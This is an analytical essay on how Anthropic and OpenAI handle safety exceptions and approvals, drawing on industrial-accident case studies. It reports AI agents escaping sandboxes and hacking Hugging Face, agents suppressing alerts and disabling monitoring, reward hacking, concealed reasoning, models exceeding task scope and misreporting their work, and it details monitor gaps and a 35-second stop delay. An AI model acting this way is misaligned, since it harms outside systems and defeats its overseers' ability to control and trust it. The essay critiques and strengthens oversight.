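Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to block conversations with its models that seem to involve help with biological weapons. It first released models with these filters in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an article about the Risk Report that Anthropic published on 14 August, reports that about 50,000 people had access and that there were around 133 million exchanges.

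The cause was a software flag, which Anthropic had meant only for internal use, that switched off logging as well as blocking. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on the security blog ai.rud.is, traffic that the filters would have flagged therefore left no record and never reached a reviewer.

This looks like an oversight rather than a deliberate decision. Someone presumably chose to exempt internal traffic from the filters, which makes sense for staff who study dangerous answers, but neither account mentions a decision to extend that exemption to contractors. The gap had existed since the filters were introduced, so there was no sudden drop in blocked conversations for anyone to notice.

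Neither account names an owner for the flag or explains how Anthropic found the gap. In April 2026, the month the gap closed, an outside tip alerted the company to a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Staff investigating the key might have found the missing filters, but The Next Web does not connect the two discoveries.

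Anthropic took quite a different approach when it deliberately narrowed the biology filter on Claude Fable 5, a public model. It consulted experts inside and outside the company about the changes, retrained the filter and verified that it still caught harmful content, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

In an October 2024 plan that is still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) also proposed to compensate for the weaker filters some partners needed by vetting those partners itself. But outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic now admits that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for. It thinks a malicious person could probably have got a job in red-teaming, which involves trying to get dangerous answers out of a model.

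### What the later check could show

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5, one of its own models, to check every message people sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

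The result is fairly reassuring about the 62 but less so about the red-teamers, because someone with bad intentions could have used red-teaming as good cover. If 35 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real attempts at misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 5% chance of missing all of them.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But the average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges, enough to spread a long project over many short conversations.

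The company also corrected an old rating. In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, it had rated the risk of its models helping someone make known types of chemical or biological weapon as very low. It now rates that risk, as of February, as low. The February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". (In August Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk of models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their intended aims, from very low to low. It attributed that change to incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to the filters.)

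Outside review did not help because it did not cover contractor traffic. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, covered the part of the February report about AI speeding up AI research.

Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that it had similar problems it did not know about. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes two that the August report already contained. In one, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster to an agent, a model that works by itself. Old instructions made it start more agents that skipped permission checks, and staff found out only when one of them deleted many jobs. In the other, Anthropic discovered that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training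 data had not worked for several generations of models. Like the shuttle waivers, these arrangements stayed in place because nobody had a reason to look at them.

Thezvi credits Anthropic with disclosing a lot that it could have kept quiet, and would have expected mistakes at least as bad. The blogger complains that such mistakes last so long and affect so much traffic before anyone notices.

### Testing models without cyber safeguards

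Anthropic's public models have classifiers that block requests for things like malware. Testers measuring how dangerous a model could be need these classifiers removed, because blocked requests make the model seem less capable than it is. Anthropic therefore gives some outside evaluators models with reduced cyber safeguards. The main substitute for those safeguards is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. In 2026, some of these models reached real computer systems during tests.

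Anthropic admits in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules for its partners. It says it also follows these rules.

| When | What the partner should do |
|---|---|
| Before testing begins | Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. Confirm that the test can be solved. |
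| Before each evaluation | Verify that the sandbox is sealed. By default it has no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the model. |
| In every prompt | State the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. |
| During each run | Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. If it goes outside the scope, alert a human and end the run. |

This is much like a permit to work, with verified isolation, a written scope and someone who can stop the work. Some details are specific to AI. Testers must check that a test is solvable, because a model given an impossible task will often look for other ways to complete it. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the claim is wrong, a model that discovers it has access has not been told not to use it.

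For tests that need internet access, Anthropic will work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its declared scope. This condition is sensible because it depends on whether someone can stop the run, not on how well the model has behaved so far. But the post does not identify who makes the final decision, specify what happens if Anthropic and the evaluator disagree, or set a time limit on a partner's access to a model with reduced safeguards.

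The rules also did not cover partners with access to Claude Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards. These partners do defensive work as well as tests, and at the end of August Anthropic was still developing a companion set of rules for them.

Anthropic is building controls to prevent its own staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These are engineering controls, and similar ones on the contractor platforms could have blocked the internal-use flag even if nobody remembered what it did.

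### The April freeze and the dismissed warnings

Anthropic trains its models partly in "environments", practice tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring has a flaw, a model can learn to get a high score without doing the task, known as reward hacking. In February 2026, staff saw signs of this in Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that had no reviewer, and adding too many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic undid three days of training and changed the environments.

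By spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. An automated system reviewed them all, but a person had to decide what to do about each warning, and faults were accumulating. Staff also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide what it is really doing.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and asked environment owners to test and fix their environments. Every fixed environment had to be re-certified before it could go into another training run. During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repair.

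The company later tested how much harm flawed environments can do by training a model on 80 of them. In simulated tests, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This result supports the case for the freeze, but a normal training run would contain a much smaller share of flawed environments.

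Even so, some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 environments are flawed, and the monitor flags 90 of those along with 90 sound ones. Half of all warnings are then false, and reviewers get used to dismissing them. If they wrongly dismiss one in five of the true warnings, 18 flawed environments stay in training, along with the 10 the monitor missed.

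Dismissing a warning is an exception because the baseline rule keeps a flagged environment out until someone has fixed it, and a dismissal lets it back in without a fix. It is also harder to spot than a waiver, which someone signs to accept a known risk. When reviewers dismiss a warning, they record that there is no risk, so nobody has to accept one. NASA staff did something similar when they marked the shuttle's seal problem as closed.

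A dismissal therefore needs a written reason and a second opinion from someone who did not build the environment and is not waiting to use it. Checking every dismissal this way would add to the backlog that caused the problem. Anthropic could instead check all dismissals for high-risk environments and a random sample of the rest, which would also let it estimate how often reviewers are wrong.

Anthropic's remedy is to tighten the criteria for dismissing a warning and to work more closely with environment owners to reduce false alarms. The owners know their environments best, but they probably also want those environments back in training.

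### Who can approve a departure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version effective 8 July) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It makes one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying it out. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, interprets the policy where it is unclear, makes sure the work has enough resources and handles reports of violations.

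This is the closest Anthropic comes to an accountable owner, but the officer and the chief executive must both approve each Risk Report and any plans that depend on it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, hear about the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create.

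The officer may not be very independent either. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took over the post from the chief technology officer. Someone who holds both jobs presumably has an interest in research progress as well as safety, a combination that NASA's technical authorities are supposed to avoid.

The policy relies mainly on disclosure when Anthropic departs from safeguards it has described in a Risk Report. Anthropic must track noteworthy deviations and report them, generally in the next Risk Report. Risk Reports come out every three to six months. The sections on Risk Reports and governance contain no separate procedure for requesting a waiver in advance. Anthropic should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but this does not apply to temporary changes. A temporary change with no expiry date can remain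 in place for a long time, as happened with the fire pumps on Piper Alpha.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, covered one type of temporary exception. Anthropic promised that if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company would reduce the risk to acceptable levels until they were. Anthropic could not act on that promise for the contractor filters while nobody knew they were off.

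Staff can anonymously report possible breaches to the officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. A complaint about the officer must also go to a board member. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

Anthropic can also change the rule itself, if the board approves after consulting the Trust. In 2024 the company found that it had completed some evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. In May 2026 it changed its threshold for help with novel biological weapons from models that could "significantly help" an attacker to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, saying that this better matched the threat. According to The Next Web, the August report concludes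 that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

Thezvi accepts that a company must sometimes relax its rules, since otherwise it could never make them strict, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. Thezvi also wants the Trust to use its power to request an outside review of the Risk Reports, which it had not done for the August one. Instead, Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal documents and messages. The review took 24 minutes and described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair but published the report anyway, saying that it would have addressed some of them in more detail given more time.

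### Casar's letter and Anthropic's reply

Members of Congress also asked Anthropic about the cyber tests. Anthropic answered their first letter on 24 August, and on 2 September Representative Greg Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient". He wrote that Anthropic had not released its logs or disclosed how often its models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, but had not fully explained which period, models and types of test those runs covered.

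Casar especially criticized how Anthropic had found the incidents. The earliest took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The criticism seems fair, because Anthropic admits that its earlier security work had missed third-party evaluations and that it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards.

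Anthropic replied that the safeguards on its public models "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". Casar objected that nobody outside the company could test this claim without the logs. The criticism holds even if the claim is true, because Anthropic had deliberately reduced those safeguards for the tests and needed other precautions in their place.

Anthropic plans to work with METR on an independent review and to publish more findings. That could reasonably substitute for releasing every log, some of which might help attackers, but only if METR can publish its conclusions in full, as Casar asked. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic could answer both questions without releasing any logs.

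## OpenAI's approval rules for training runs after July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint, which IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises.

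OpenAI has since written rules on who must approve a training run and built a system that can cut off a model's output. Most of the evidence about both comes from OpenAI itself.

### Gaps in monitoring

OpenAI uses a model to monitor its other models and raise an alert if something looks wrong. In August the company paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores. The two-week pause covered the latest models meant for release. The company said it had used the time partly to expand the coverage of its monitoring, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI*, an article by the analyst firm Constellation Research.

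OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, states that the company "now" monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. These statements imply that before July some models used tools unmonitored. "Most" could mean 60% or 99% of settings, and the settings left out matter more than the percentage because a single unmonitored run is enough to cause an incident.

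Monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, according to an OpenAI estimate reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. (The article calls this a fifth of a computing cluster, but an extra 20% is a sixth of the new total.) A team short of computing power would have a good reason to ask for an exemption, so someone outside the team should decide whether to grant it.

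### From safety case to veto

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, contains guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documents "should be required" before any such run continues. Requiring them before a run continues, and not only before it starts, is sensible because training changes the model after the initial approval.

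The fullest account of the procedure is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The main steps are:

1. The training team writes a safety case for the run. It has to cover how training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how the sandbox contains the model, and how monitoring would catch whatever gets past the other two.
2. Another staff member writes a "dissent report", which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
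3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. The senior leaders in charge of the run answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident. Their performance reviews take this into account.
5. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is true.
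6. If someone finds a problem that could undermine the case, staff immediately start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.
7. After a serious incident, OpenAI looks for the root cause, notifies affected outsiders quickly and publishes its findings.

Suppose a team wants to continue training a model that writes software, and claims in its safety case that the sandbox has no route to the internet. The dissenter notices that the sandbox shares a store of downloaded files with other systems, and asks whether anyone has tried to escape the sandbox through that store. Nobody has, so the head of safety vetoes the run until someone does. Two weeks later, an engineer on a different project finds a flaw in the same sandbox software. Every run that relies on the software has to pause, including those whose safety cases were sound when the reviewers read them.

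The dissent report is probably the best idea in the guidelines. A dissenter has time to look for faults and is told to write them down, whereas OpenAI's testers could offer only a vague unease about GPT-4o in 2025. But the training team only has to respond to the report, and could do so without fixing anything. The Chinese wording also doesn't make clear whether the dissenter comes from a different team. A close colleague of the authors would be no more independent than a peer reviewer of software.

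When reviewers work independently, individual vetoes catch serious flaws much more often than a majority vote. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw. At least one will spot it 87.5% of the time, while a majority will do so only 50% of the time. However, three people who read the same document and trust the same author do not work independently. If they always notice or miss the same things, the chance is 50% under either rule.

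Two of the three listed reviewers also have research jobs, and the research lead may be reviewing a run they are responsible for. Only the head of safety has a main job other than research. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but would also give vetoes to the board and ordinary technical staff, so that they aren't all held at one level of management.

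Thezvi would also count an event as an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. Research on accountability suggests judging leaders on how they made a decision, but a count of incidents is easier to put in a performance review. A leader who loses a bonus for each incident has a reason to classify a blocked escape attempt as something else.

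Pausing a training run may not undo its effects, because developers can use one model's output to train or score another. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, says OpenAI wants staff to be able to trace all such uses of a misaligned model. Without records of these uses, restoring an earlier version of the misaligned model would leave its influence on other models in place.

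### Which rules are in force

In September OpenAI said it was still putting its guidelines in place and expected to revise them. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. The table gives the latest published status of each measure.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| An approved safety case for research jobs in which a model acts as an agent | Required by November 2026 |
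| A central system that can stop those jobs | In use across OpenAI's research computers by November |
| A safety review before a model moves to the next stage, such as internal use | Required by November |
| Dissent reports, individual vetoes, and accountability through performance reviews | Guidelines that OpenAI was putting in place in September |
| A pause when new facts undermine a safety case | Guideline that OpenAI was putting in place in September |
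| Safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation | A long-term aim |

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with the company's duties under Californian and European law, applies to released models and, in some cases, to internal ones. Most of the rules for approving a training run therefore seem to be voluntary, and OpenAI can change them when it likes.

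OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after another escape in September. It resumed training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines and more than five weeks before announcing the system that checks for a safety case. The restarted runs may well have had safety cases, but outsiders had no way to tell.

### Control Room

That system is Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. A researcher's program registers each new job with Control Room and gets a unique number. If a model will act as an agent in the job, the researcher must also link it to an approved safety case.

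Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. A researcher or a monitoring system can stop the job by sending a stop order with its number, and the engine then rejects every later request from that job.

A stop order can take up to 35 seconds to take effect. Control Room handles so many requests that the engines store its recent answers for a short time, so a job can continue under an old approval until the stored answer expires. If 700 agents each took one action every five seconds, they would take another 4,900 actions in those 35 seconds. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

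OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write many different programs and change them often, so a stop that depended on each program could fail. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that a stopped program may keep running but can't get more output from the model through the controlled engines. On Piper Alpha, the operators could start pump A regardless of the permits. Control Room works more like a lock on the pump, because an agent without a valid job number gets no output.

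If Control Room fails, the engines reject all requests until it is working again. When OpenAI announced the system, this applied only to research on its most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI also checks constantly for models running outside the system, which is necessary because a stop order can't reach a job that never registered.

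Control Room can confirm that a job has an approved safety case, but not that the case is correct. A researcher could presumably link a job that uses a new tool to a case that reviewers approved before the tool existed. Someone should therefore pick jobs at random and compare what each job is doing with what the reviewers approved, as a permit auditor does by visiting the worksite.

According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published any independent tests of Control Room, or figures on how often it has stopped jobs and how many of those stops were false alarms. False alarms matter for safety because researchers who lose a day's work to a mistaken stop will want an exemption, and because reviewers can mistake real warnings for false alarms, as Anthropic's reviewers did with correct warnings about training environments.

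### Two and a half hours in September

In September, a model in training exploited a configuration error, got limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI told reporters that its monitor had caught this, according to The Insider.

The alert reportedly came at 10:02, someone acknowledged it at 10:05, and the run stopped at 12:34. If these unconfirmed times are right, the run continued for 2 hours and 32 minutes after the alert, and for 2 hours and 29 minutes after someone acknowledged it.

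Under OpenAI's guidelines, a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time. That rule would probably not have helped here, because somebody responded within three minutes. Control Room might not have helped either, since its 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. It would have saved nearly all of the delay if staff decided by 10:10 and then struggled to shut the run down, but almost none if they spent the two and a half hours deciding what to do.

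The Insider does not identify who could have stopped the run that morning. The Indian Express describes priority alerts that go to an on-call person. The guidelines, however, give vetoes to senior leaders, who may be in a meeting or asleep. Now that a researcher can send a stop order through Control Room, the on-call person may no longer need anyone's help to halt a job. They may still feel they need permission to interrupt an expensive run, as the manager of the Claymore platform did while Piper Alpha burned.

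A second deadline would fix this. After acknowledging an alert, the on-call person could have ten minutes to record a reason for continuing, and the job would stop if they did not. If they were unsure and did nothing, the run would then stop instead of continuing, as apparently happened in September.

### Who decides on exceptions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets baseline rules for models that could help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

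The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs, a role that in NASA's terms is concurrence rather than approval. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

The September guidelines seem to give the head of safety more power than the whole advisory group, because the head of safety can veto a training run alone, while the group can only advise against releasing a model. The account by 卜 does not mention any procedure for overruling a veto, so it is unclear what would happen if the head of safety refused a run that the chief executive wanted. According to OpenAI's November account, its decisions at each stage "may" go to the advisory group, so somebody must choose which ones do, and that choice affects how much review a model gets.

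The framework calls for a halt to further development of any model at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it decides when the halt ends. This began to matter in practice in 2026, when OpenAI's models reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to eWeek.

Another clause lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

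The clause assumes that one company's strict safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous capability is freely available. This is partly true, because an attacker who can use the rival's model doesn't need OpenAI's, but a second source could still be cheaper, better or easier to reach. The clause is a standing exception with conditions written in advance, like an entry in an airline's minimum equipment list. But an outside regulator approves the airline's list, while OpenAI decides whether it has met its own conditions. Requiring OpenAI's safeguards only to stay above the rival's also lets the least careful company determine the minimum, and none of the conditions sets an end date for the adjustment.

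OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, so the clause may change. According to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report in the Greek trade publication InfoCom, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed shared standards that would require every company to prove its safeguards before a model passed a set level of ability. The clause would then be less necessary, because a careful company would lose less by waiting.

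The proposal leaves open who would enforce these standards. It would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published its scores, but calculated them with internal code that nobody outside the company can check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements in reasoning.

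### Objecting inside the company

OpenAI will sometimes act on an objection. In September it cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after researchers raised concerns during internal tests. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi, the model was less honest with users about what it had done than its predecessor, and it tended to go beyond a task without asking permission. Altman described the decision as normal business, saying users would not have liked the model. The researchers had test results to support their concerns, so the case does not show how OpenAI would treat a warning about a risk that nobody could yet measure.

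Around the time it published the guidelines, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. It insists that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three believe that OpenAI dismissed them for advocating safety and that the stated reasons were a pretext.

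Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI says there was a further breach of trust but has not described it. The dispute could still affect the dissent reports, because a researcher asked to write one about a senior leader's project will remember the three colleagues, whichever side was right. OpenAI could reassure people by publishing how many dissent reports changed or stopped a training run.

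David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* summarises his view that the company rushes from one launch to the next and that its main problem is its culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson thinks AI companies should have backup systems like those nuclear plants use to contain human error, and Control Room is a step towards that. A new approval form would do much less to address his complaint if staff had to fill it in between launches.

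### The lawsuit and the outside assessors

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he said the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also cited OpenAI's own report, from early October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If so, expanding monitoring would not be enough unless OpenAI also protected the monitors.

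CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta's claim that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK, the figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A company that looks hard for incidents will find more of them, so the number is weak evidence of whether OpenAI is more careless than its rivals.

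OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, while Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively and shared information. No court has ruled on these claims.

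Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make OpenAI give up profits from any misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The two named defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the other orders could matter much more. The complaint allows up to 100 more defendants to be added, but so far it does not name a person who approved the July tests.

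Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that the nonprofit must ultimately answer for how OpenAI handled the incident. It says that when OpenAI restructured, state attorneys general secured commitments that left the nonprofit in full control of safety decisions. This identifies an accountable body but not an accountable person.

On the day California sued, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as each assessment requires. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its separate commitments under a voluntary accord with the White House.

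Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

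These reports should provide better evidence than OpenAI's own posts. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to work against their developers, that tough tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The claims don't cover whether anyone at OpenAI has ever vetoed a training run.

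## What has to hold for these controls to work on AI changes

Permits, waivers and dissent reports depend on much the same conditions, and most of the cases so far lacked at least one of them. The table applies the five questions from the beginning to each case.

| Case | What counted as a departure? | Who reviewed it? | Who owned it? | When did it end? | Who could say no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
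| Flixborough bypass, 1974 | Nothing. Staff saw plumbing work. | Nobody with the right expertise | Nobody | No date set | An outside engineer might have, but nobody called him |
| Piper Alpha relief valve, 1988 | A job under permit | The day shift | A permit holder by day, nobody by night | The permit stopped at 6 pm, but the pipe stayed open | Night operators, who did not know |
| Challenger seals, 1983–86 | A broken fail-safe rule, then damaged seals | Mainly the booster project | Mulloy, who also ran the project | Staff closed the file by mistake | Senior managers, who did not know about the constraint |
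| Columbia foam, 2003 | Foam loss, which managers came to treat as maintenance | The shuttle programme | Managers as a group | After the flight, because managers moved the deadline | The same managers |
| US submarines since 1963 | Any departure from a certified specification | Two organisations outside the programme | The programme manager | Varies | Either outside organisation |
| Nimrod fire hazard, 2006 | Hazards still open in a safety case | An adviser who had not read the reports | A team leader who also had to cut costs | It did not | The team leader |
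| Spanair probe heater, 2008 | A fault on an approved list | The list's authors, then a supervisor | The captain | After ten days at most | The captain |
| CrowdStrike file, 2024 | Program changes, but not rule files | An automatic check | Nobody identified | After 78 minutes | Only the automatic check |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | A new version of the model | Automated tests, experts and a user trial | "OpenAI" | After about four days | Nobody identified; testers could only advise |
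| Grok prompt, May 2025 | An edit to the prompt | Nobody, because someone got round the review | Nobody identified | After the public had seen the replies | Reviewers, if the edit had reached them |
| Anthropic's contractor filters, 2025–26 | Nothing. Nobody noticed the gap. | Nobody | Nobody identified | After about eleven months | Nobody, because nobody knew |
| OpenAI training run, September 2026 | A model reaching the internet | A monitor, then a person | Nobody identified | About two and a half hours after the alert | Unclear |

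Most of these cases were included because something went wrong, so the table cannot show how often the controls succeed, but it does show where they tend to fail. The bypass, the CrowdStrike file and the contractor filters all failed at the first question. AI companies are especially exposed to this kind of failure because one line of text or a software flag can change what a model does for millions of people.

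### What the rule covers

People can only request exceptions to rules that have been written down. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison by the AI safety organisation Future of Life Institute, lists safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Even a good framework is usually too general for daily decisions. An engineer who wants to exempt an account from a filter needs a narrower rule, such as "the biology filter runs on every conversation with anyone outside the company", which clearly covers contractors.

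A company can test its rule by giving two engineers the same ten recent changes and asking each separately which ones needed an exception. If they disagree about three or four, the rule is too vague to enforce.

The company also has to define what counts as a change. A workable definition is anything that alters what a model has learned, what instructions it receives, what it can reach, who can use it, or which safeguards apply. This covers model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), prompts, filters, tools, access and the settings that partners get. It also covers code updates like the one that brought old instructions back into Grok's prompt in July 2025. The engineer who wrote that update may not have known it would affect the prompt, so software should compare the full text a model receives before and after every update and flag any difference.

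### What a reviewer can foresee

A competent reviewer at Flixborough could have calculated the force on the pipe. No such calculation exists for most changes to a model's weights, but some other AI changes are much easier to assess.

| Change | Example | Can a reviewer foresee the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training on users' ratings | Poorly. Someone has to test the new model. |
| Prompt | Telling the model to match a user's tone | Partly. Ordinary conversations are easier to guess than extreme ones. |
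| Filter | Exempting a group of testers | Fairly well, if the reviewer knows who is in the group |
| Tool | Letting the model search the web | Partly. The reviewer can list what it could reach, but not what it will try. |
| Access | Giving contractors an unreleased model | Fairly well, if people don't share accounts |
| Partner settings | Removing cyber safeguards for an evaluator | Partly. The reviewer can check the people and the sandbox, but the model may still surprise them. |

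When a change is to a model's weights, the reviewer's job is mostly to choose the tests and to decide, before seeing any results, which results would stop the release. The tests have to cover all the parts of the change combined, because each part of the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial on its own.

Companies can also test their reviewers' judgment by having them write down what they expect each change to do, then comparing those predictions with what happened. If predictions about new weights are no better than guesses, the company should rely less on sign-offs for those changes and more on slow release.

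### Forty requests a day

A wide definition of change produces many requests. Suppose a company gets 40 a day and a proper review takes 90 minutes. That is 60 hours of work a day, but five reviewers with six hours each have only 30. They finish 20 requests a day, so the backlog grows by 20 a day, and after one working week a new request waits another week for review. The reviewers could keep up by spending 45 minutes on each request, but that is half the time a proper review takes.

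Sorting the requests lets reviewers handle them in the time available. If ten requests get a full review, taking 15 hours in total, and thirty get a ten-minute screen, taking another 5, the reviewers need 20 hours. The surveys of software teams support light checks for ordinary changes, although they mostly concern failures that a team can reverse.

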